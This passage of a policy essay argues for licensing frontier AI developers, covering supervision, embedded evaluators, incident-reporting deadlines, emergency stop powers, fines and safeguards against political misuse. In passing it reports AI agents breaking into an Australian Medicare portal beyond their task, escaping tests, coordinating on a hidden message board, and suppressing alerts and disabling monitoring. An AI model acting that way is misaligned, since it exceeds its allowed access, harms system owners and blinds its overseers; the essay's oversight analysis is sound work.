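Whistleblowers need protection when they talk to outside testers as well as to officials. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. California's law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities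 or the right people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. A licensing law should protect any employee who speaks to the regulator or to an evaluator it has approved.

Computing providers' records are most useful for checking what developers report. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the licensing example, reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual American threshold. Its cloud provider's records show that it rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, which could have performed up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Chips are idle some of the time, so Larkfield may be telling the truth, but officials would know to ask about the difference.

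### How bank supervisors use information

Bank supervisors combine most of these sources. They can read a bank's internal risk assessments, interview its staff at any level, examine new products before launch and require changes. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as the combination of strong information-gathering powers and the discretion to act on what officials learn. The two depend on each other. An official who may ask for any document must choose which to read, and one who finds a danger no rule covers needs some power to respond.

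In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time reading reports, some of which the banks sent every day. Supervisors usually begin by asking whether a bank has a sound way to find and control its risks. They examine the underlying data when the subject is especially important or the bank's answers seem wrong. An AI supervisor could likewise begin by asking how Larkfield tests its models, then rerun any test with a surprising result. At the Federal Reserve's staffing level, overseeing five developers would take 75 to 100 supervisors.

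Wills would bar companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials might at first only spread good safety practices from one developer to another, and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious danger. They would also learn about new capabilities that a company had not announced. This is the best argument for continuous supervision, because a company can use a model internally without a launch that would prompt an inspection.

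Supervision also has drawbacks. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use it only where no other kind of regulation would work, because it gives officials real power, sometimes with limited accountability. Companies may not know how to comply, and a supervisor who dislikes a company can make things difficult for it.

Supervisors can also do too little with the information they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

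Outsiders find this hard to spot, because supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential. Bank and nuclear regulators use several safeguards, such as reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years, having another body review their work and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. They also conduct horizontal examinations, in which officials ask several companies about the same issue at once. These would be easy to run with five developers, and would quickly show whether one team was more lenient than the others.

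An AI regulator should also give written reasons whenever it orders a change, and let the developer appeal. Informal requests are harder to control, because a developer that needs another approval next month may comply with a request even if it would have appealed a formal order. Supervisors should keep a record of these requests for auditors and the legislature's oversight committee.

### Inspectors and evaluators inside the company

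The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most. Among bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest American banks, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices. An AI inspector could read most documents remotely, but working at the company would make it easier to study a model without copying it and to hear doubts that engineers don't put in writing.

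On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access that employees have. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

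Both companies also tried to control what evaluators could publish, at least until 5 October, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

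OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
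| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | OpenAI can request redactions; findings from staff interviews need its confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. A licensing inspector would first check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, but thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will do this. He adds that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

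No law required OpenAI to give outside evaluators access, and it calls this the first phase. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, which is a useful protection. But the differences between the agreements show the weakness of voluntary access. Each company chose its evaluators and negotiated terms with them, and could offer worse terms next year.

Six people is also very few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose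 judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Relying on the developer's own tests

Even a hundred supervisors would have to leave many tests to the developers. American aircraft certification shows the appeal and the risks of this. The law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best, and the FAA could not afford to hire enough engineers to check every part. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

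The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both fatal crashes that sensor gave false readings.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA paid it less attention and delegated more of the checking. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the software. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing the FAA's work, 39%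 of respondents reported what they saw as potential undue pressure.

Delegation can work. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from 2009 to 2025, while flying many aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped certify. But aircraft engineers can work from agreed standards and decades of accident reports, which AI developers lack. The FAA's main mistake was relying on Boeing's description of MCAS to decide how closely to examine it, and then not looking again when the design changed.

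An AI regulator could easily do the same if a developer called a new ability a minor update. It should therefore decide what to delegate only after its own staff have examined the system, and reconsider whenever the developer makes a significant change. A developer's employees who run tests for the regulator should report directly to the regulator, and the developer should need its consent to dismiss or reassign them. Congress took a similar approach to aircraft in 2020, when it required the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the approval of a critical system.

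### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI tested an agent by asking it to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get private data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and copied public and non-public files. Investigators found no sign that it had taken anyone's personal information.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, Australian time. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the public uses for security tips. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

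The Paypers gives the deadlines for reporting incidents as 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's forthcoming law. California's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 started the clock when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that would make a reasonable person believe one had happened. When the governor signed it, her office described the 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That is later than the point of reasonable belief, so when the clock starts depends on the exact wording of the amended law.

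The table applies both deadlines to the Medicare case, using Australian dates. The last starting date is invented, because OpenAI has not said when it finished checking the facts.

| When the clock starts | 72 hours ends | 15 days ends | Was the 10 September email late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in, 19 June | 22 June | 4 July | By 80 or 68 days |
| OpenAI's record of it, 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | By 26 or 14 days |
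| The end of OpenAI's checks, say 8 September | 11 September | 23 September | No |

If the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer finishes its own investigation, the developer can meet almost any deadline. Starting it at the break-in would be too strict, because both deadlines would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. The best starting point is when the developer has reason to suspect an incident. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach after they become aware of it and lets them send further details later. An AI regulator could do the same, with a short first warning followed by a full report.

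The two states' deadlines probably would not have helped Australia. The reports go to state officials, who have no general duty to tell a foreign victim. Also, California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and its other categories fit the Medicare case poorly. A licensing law should cover unauthorised access to other people's computers and require the developer to warn the owner as well as the regulator.

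Even if OpenAI had met a 72-hour reporting deadline, Australia would not have learned of the break-in until 15 August, 57 days after it happened, because OpenAI took 54 days to notice it. A deadline that starts at discovery can even reward a company for not looking for break-ins, since it doesn't have to report one until it finds it.

Warning signs are easy to miss. OpenAI staff noticed as early as May that agents in separate tests were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). When the service hosting the board crashed, OpenAI rebuilt it and wiped the messages. Companies have also disclosed some break-ins only after independent researchers found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

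The licence should require developers to keep their agents' logs and search them regularly. If a company reviews its logs every 60 days, an average of 30 days will pass before a review can find an incident. Weekly reviews would shorten that delay by more than 26 days, to three and a half, while cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would save at most 12.

The regulator could also plant harmless fake incidents and measure how long a developer takes to find them. AI agents must not be able to interfere with the monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's lawsuit against the company (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

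The Australian government's security agencies had not detected the break-in, and staff first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). A regulator needs a contact point that someone watches day and night, and staff who can understand the reports it receives.

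### Should the testing institutes become the regulators?

AISI in Britain and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) in the United States already employ people who could run many of these tests. AISI can only advise, and Ritchie compares it to a fire alarm without sprinklers. Turning each institute into the regulator would keep scarce experts together and let testers who found a serious danger act on it immediately, without having to persuade another agency.

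The main objection is that companies would become less open with an institute that could punish them. Voluntary cooperation has produced useful results. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. CAISI showed that an attacker could combine the flaws with another technique to take control of the computer systems the agent was using, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the source for this account, promotes the partnership but is specific about the flaws. A regulator could have required OpenAI to submit the product for testing, but compelling its engineers to be candid would have been much harder.

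Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by separating some voluntary reporting from enforcement. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the FAA. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Anonymity would protect five AI developers much less than it protects thousands of pilots, because officials could often guess which company a report was about.

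Ritchie would keep AISI separate from the regulator and strictly limit what AISI could pass on. He notes that companies already trust AISI not to share their secrets with Britain's competition and communications regulators. He also worries about relying on companies' goodwill, because they may have less reason to share their models as the models become more dangerous, and a warning from AISI could expose a company to lawsuits if the company did nothing.

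OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in June 2026, in which the American centre would test every frontier model before release but could not block any of them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer could release its model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The centre would also develop its test methods with the companies whose models it was testing.

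Keeping AISI separate from the regulator makes more sense in Britain than a similar separation would in the United States. AISI needs cooperation from American companies that British law can't easily reach, so it has more to lose by becoming a regulator. American officials could compel most of the leading developers to cooperate, and could put testing and enforcement in separate teams within one body. Britain's regulator would still need enough testers to check developers' evidence itself. AISI should also have to tell the regulator about any imminent and serious danger. Otherwise, one part of the government might know that a model was unsafe while licensing officials approved it.

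### Trade secrets and classified findings

Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will take their methods to rivals. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban makes sense for private evaluators, but having company staff watch the teams would discourage employees from speaking honestly.

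The law should let the regulator see anything relevant except legally privileged advice, and set separate rules for what it can publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may work for other companies. Public officials don't need that restriction, because they can be prosecuted for leaking trade secrets, and a regulator has to compare companies. A regulator would also need to know about a new architecture because it might let a model reason in a form that people can't read, which would make the model harder to monitor.

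Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted copy of each published report with a regulator, and that somebody have the power to settle disputes over redactions. This would stop a company from hiding an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. Because the regulator would then hold secrets from all five developers, its inspectors should examine model weights on the developer's premises and leave them there. The regulator should also delete sensitive files it no longer needs.

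Classified findings are harder to handle. A test might show that a model helps with a weapon, but the officials who ran it might be unable to explain the result to the engineer who has to fix the model. Khan warns that the government doesn't yet have workable arrangements for security clearances and for sharing this kind of information. Each developer should keep a few engineers with clearance. The regulator should publish what it has ordered and the general type of danger, even when it can't publish the evidence. Secrecy could also protect the regulator from criticism of its mistakes, so a legislative committee with access to classified material should be able to read the full file.

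## Enforcing the rules on a few very large companies

Regulators need several ways to respond when a company breaks the rules. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that officials should start with persuasion, punish companies that don't respond, and keep the power to close a company for the rare case where nothing else works. Companies take persuasion more seriously when they know that harsher measures could follow. A regulator that could only give advice or close a company would rarely do more than advise, because nobody would expect it to shut down a huge developer over a late report.

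### Seven steps

The sequence below is a proposal for frontier developers. It borrows from British workplace safety and banking law, and the time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company's usual supervisor | A concern, even without a breach | Same day | None, since the company may decline it |
| Improvement notice | A senior supervisor | Good reason to believe there is a breach | Issued within days, with at least 21 days to comply | To a tribunal; the notice waits for the result |
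| Added licence condition | A licensing panel | A risk that the licence doesn't cover | 28 days, including time for the company to respond | To a tribunal; the condition applies meanwhile |
| Fine | A panel that took no part in the investigation | Proof that a breach probably happened | About six months | To a tribunal; payment waits |
| Suspension of a model or training run | The head of the regulator | Strong grounds to expect serious harm, or a serious breach of a safety condition | Hours | To a court; the suspension stays in force unless a judge lifts it |
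| Loss of licence | The regulator's full board | Grave or repeated breaches that lesser measures have not fixed | Months | To a court; the company keeps its licence meanwhile, but any suspension continues |
| Personal liability | The fines panel, or a criminal court for deliberate defiance | Failure to take reasonable steps, or proof of intent | Months or years | To a tribunal or a higher court |

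Suppose an agent belonging to Larkfield, the imaginary developer, escapes from a test and reaches a supplier's server. Supervisors advise Larkfield to disconnect its test computers from the internet, which might solve the problem that afternoon. If Larkfield does nothing for a week, the supervisors issue an improvement notice that names the licence condition it is breaking and sets a deadline. If no condition covers the problem, the licensing panel can add one.

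Fines and suspensions need different evidence because a fine punishes something the company has already done, while a suspension prevents something it might do next. Officials can spend six months proving a breach before imposing a fine, but if they needed the same proof to suspend a dangerous model, the harm might come first. They should also be free to suspend a model without trying milder penalties first, since one that is helping somebody build a weapon has to be stopped at once, however good its developer's record.

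Personal liability can accompany any of the other steps. British regulators can fine or ban a senior bank manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million. An AI licence could name the executives responsible for security, testing and internal use. Executives who fear a personal fine may stop putting their doubts in writing, so the regulator should treat early reporting as strong evidence that they acted reasonably.

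### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If the gain is G and the chance of detection is p, the fine must exceed G/p to deter it.

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. If a developer of this size gained 10% of one month's revenue by releasing a model early, it would gain about $542 million. If the regulator had a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the fine would have to exceed $542 million ÷ 0.5, or about $1.1 billion, to deter it. The 10% and the 50% are assumptions, and the calculation also treats all the extra revenue as profit.

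| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.6 billion | 0.9% |
| 50% | $1.1 billion | 1.7% |
| 25% | $2.2 billion | 3.3% |
| 10% | $5.4 billion | 8.3% |

New York's maximum penalty of $3 million, which applies to repeat violations, is about 24 minutes of this developer's revenue. The gain from early release is 180 times larger, so the penalty would not deter it even if every violation were detected.

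The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation, so a developer that broke one rule for 30 days would owe at most $30 million. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $10 million a day, but the early release in this example earns about $18 million a day. Fines alone would not deter it, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The bill also allows court injunctions and up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an emergency order. Both would probably worry executives more than fines.

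The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with $65 billion in turnover, the limit is $1.95 billion, which is above the $1.1 billion needed. But the law uses turnover from the previous financial year, and AI companies can grow quickly. If the developer had only $10 billion in turnover the year before, the limit would be $300 million. Its turnover that year would have to be at least $36 billion for the EU's maximum fine to be large enough.

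A licensing law should therefore base its maximum fine on the company's current revenue rate. A limit of 10%, the figure in EU competition law, would be enough in this example as long as the chance of detection was above about 8%. The regulator could also confiscate the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the additional fine would then need to exceed only $542 million.

Even a well-designed fine may not deter a developer, because being first with a much better model might win it new investors and long contracts worth far more than 10% of a month's revenue. The harm from a dangerous model could also be much larger than any fine the developer could pay. Fines work best for late reports, missing records and similar breaches, where the gain is modest and the harm is not immediate.

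### The June 2026 suspension

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary model reviews, which expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

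Export controls can affect a model's American users too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written before these events, explains that an "export" can include showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company that a particular activity needs a licence. A company that serves millions of people online can't easily check everyone's nationality, so the quickest way to comply may be to withdraw the model completely.

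Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued in federal court. At the end of June the department lifted the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau and colleagues. The suspension had lasted nearly three weeks.

The episode shows that a government can stop a leading developer's newest models very quickly without a licensing law. Anthropic complied, and officials did not have to wait for Congress. If the models were dangerous, that speed was a considerable advantage.

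Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the export controls on Anthropic's models were justified. The Commerce Department cited national security risks but published no test that the models had failed or that Anthropic could meet to have the controls lifted. The controls ended after informal negotiations, so other developers could not learn what would satisfy the government next time. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

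Export controls also have gaps as a safety tool. They generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restrictions, so they could not easily restrict an open-weight model after its release. They might also let a developer's American employees keep using a dangerous model inside the company.

The government could have acted quickly without giving up standards. A statute can let officials stop a model within hours, provided they give written reasons and soon defend them before a judge.

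### Comparing the stop powers

Officials in Brussels already have a legal power to take a model off the market. American politicians and Anthropic have proposed several others.

| Power | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Who decides | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission considers a restriction "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | The developer can challenge the decision afterwards |
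| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | No ordinary review until a final order, which may come 45 days later |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials | The developer can seek an injunction while the order is in force |
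| Anthropic's October draft | A company's proposal | Imminent risk of harm, with the same figures as the FRONTIER Act | Federal government | A judge must approve first |
| June export controls | Used, then lifted | National security, with no published test | Commerce Department | Very limited review |

**The European Union.** The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. It can impose the 3% fine on a developer that disobeys an order, but it must first send its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The law sets no emergency timetable, so this process suits a persistent breach better than a model that is already attacking computer networks.

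Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's training, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could do so without notice if the danger was too urgent to warn the developer first.

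The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, which would need a written finding and would last 90 days, with renewals only on a new finding. If the Secretary missed that window, he or she could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, so the developer would have good reason to wait until the tenth day to ask for a hearing.

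The order would cover fine-tuned copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could make a small change and release an equally dangerous model under a new name. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer ignore it, which might include a cloud provider.

Trahan's November outline would add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It would also make federal law a minimum that states could exceed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It will lapse when this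 Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a "kill switch" for AI models. He revived the idea in a September 2026 order to state agencies, according to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations, released in November, would let state officials order a model to stop immediately. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had gone wrong, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

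CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the kill switch is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Large developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, which is useful because a shutdown order does nothing if the developer has lost track of where copies of its model are running. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

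None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a bill among lawmakers. The bill would let the federal government block a model only with a judge's approval, and it would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that other critics doubt anyone would use the power to block a model, because its threshold is so high.

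### Is the threshold too high?

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as Anthropic's threshold, so the same criticism applies to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal caused no reported deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Secretary could argue that agents that had escaped once might do far worse next time, but the developer could reply that this was speculation.

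The bill's reporting duties cover more events than its stop power does. Developers would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, describes the result as a government that can see a lot but "still only act on large events".

A high threshold makes sense for a power to stop a company that has broken no rule. Licensing gives the regulator a second, less demanding reason to act. If officials could show that Larkfield had promised to isolate its test computers and had not done so, they could stop the tests until it did, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The law should therefore contain both powers, with catastrophic risk as the test for emergencies and a serious breach of a safety condition as the test for ordinary suspensions.

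Both powers depend on somebody reporting the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But the largest developers would choose and pay their own auditors. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The California recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors instead, which would make it easier for them to report a problem when doing so would stop a model.

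### Should a judge approve the order first?

Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from an official with a grudge. Approval need not take long, because American federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The harder problem is that a judge may have to assess classified evidence about a technology specialists disagree about, while the model is still running.

The FRONTIER Act would go too far in the other direction. No court could review a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional claims, and the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. A developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $8 billion if a mistaken order stopped all its models for 45 days. That is more than seven times the deterrent fine, which the developer could appeal before paying.

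American surveillance law has a good compromise for emergencies. The attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI regulator could likewise order a model stopped at once, but the order would lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge should have a technical adviser who works for neither the regulator nor the company. To get the order confirmed, the regulator should have to prove a serious breach or show strong grounds to expect harm, but it should not have to prove that the harm will occur.

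### Would anybody revoke a licence?

In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for Enron. The firm collapsed, leaving large companies with four big auditors instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The same year, prosecutors agreed not to put KPMG, another of the big auditors, on trial over illegal tax shelters if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor.

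Banks have benefited from similar caution. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle an American money-laundering case. Republican staff of a congressional committee later reported that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the officials feared that charges would harm the financial system.

An AI regulator would face the same problem, because so many businesses and government departments would rely on each licensee. If it revoked one developer's licence, the others might not have enough computing power to take on all of that developer's customers at once. The largest developer could therefore reasonably expect to keep its licence after a breach that would put a smaller one out of business.

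American experience in 2026 suggests that smaller steps are more credible than a full shutdown. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and suspended its newest models in June, but neither decision closed the company. A government will sometimes give up one supplier or product when it has alternatives, but that is weak evidence that it would shut down everything a developer offers.

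The Federal Reserve imposed a useful intermediate penalty on Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its management. The limit, which lasted until June 2025, held back the bank's growth but let existing customers keep their accounts.

An AI regulator could impose several restrictions of this kind:

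- It could freeze the next training run while existing models stayed in service.
- It could make the developer return customers to an earlier approved version of a model.
- It could order the developer to switch off a dangerous feature, such as an agent's ability to use the internet.
- It could bar the developer from taking new customers.
- It could appoint a monitor at the developer's expense, with the right to attend safety meetings and see internal messages.

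Freezing the next training run is probably the strongest of these. It does not harm current customers, and each week of delay helps the developer's rivals. If the danger came from a model already in use, a freeze would not be enough, and the regulator would have to withdraw a feature or restore an earlier version.

Publicity could add to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. If news of a suspended training run lowered that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $13 billion, about twelve times the deterrent fine in the earlier example. Officials who knew of an order in advance could profit from it, so the law should ban them from trading in AI shares.

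The regulator can also make the threat of revocation more believable by preparing for it. After the 2008 financial crisis, large banks had to write plans for their own orderly closure. A licence could require a developer to write a similar plan, showing how it would keep an older, safer model running for essential customers for 90 days while they switched to another supplier. Government departments should have a second supplier and practise switching to it every year. Without this preparation, the threat will weaken as more of the economy depends on the same few companies.

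### Safeguards against political misuse

A president who can suspend a model can use the threat to punish a critic, demand changes to what a chatbot says about politics or help a friend's company. The June suspension came four months after the same administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. Without published reasons, nobody could rule out that the suspension was a punishment, though the timing does not prove it. The same risk exists in California, where a future governor with presidential ambitions might see a political advantage in a dramatic shutdown. CalMatters reports that many people expect Newsom to run for president.

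The FRONTIER Act contains several good protections. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order, describe what the developer could do to end it, and respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that broke this rule.

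An official might avoid the rule by giving a different reason for restricting a model. The Commerce Department cited national security in June, and a future administration could do so again. A court might find that the reason was a pretext, but this would take time. A licensing law should therefore require officials to use its procedure whenever they restrict a model because of what it can do, whatever reason they give.

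The FRONTIER Act also leaves the decision to a politician. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but could overrule a specialist who thought the model was safe. In a licensing regime, the regulator should decide on its own evidence. Ministers could ask it to consider an order, but only in writing, and the regulator would publish the request once that was safe.

Officials can also show political favour by doing nothing. Suppose an auditor warns that two developers have the same dangerous flaw, and officials stop only the one whose chief executive has criticised the president. The FRONTIER Act would require twice-yearly reports to Congress on the orders the Secretary issued, renewed or lifted, but not on the warnings the Secretary ignored. The regulator should have to report those warnings too and explain why it did not act. When it acts against one developer,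 it should also check the others for the same problem and tell the legislature what it found. With only five companies to check, this would take little extra work and quickly expose unequal treatment.

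## Independence, funding, staff and the first two years

A regulator that can stop a product worth billions of dollars will come under pressure from politicians and from the companies it licenses. Politicians can replace its leaders, cut its budget or change the law it operates under. Companies can hire its staff, supply its tools and threaten to invest elsewhere. The law can't remove this pressure, but it can slow the effects and make the pressure easier for outsiders to see.

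### One head or five commissioners

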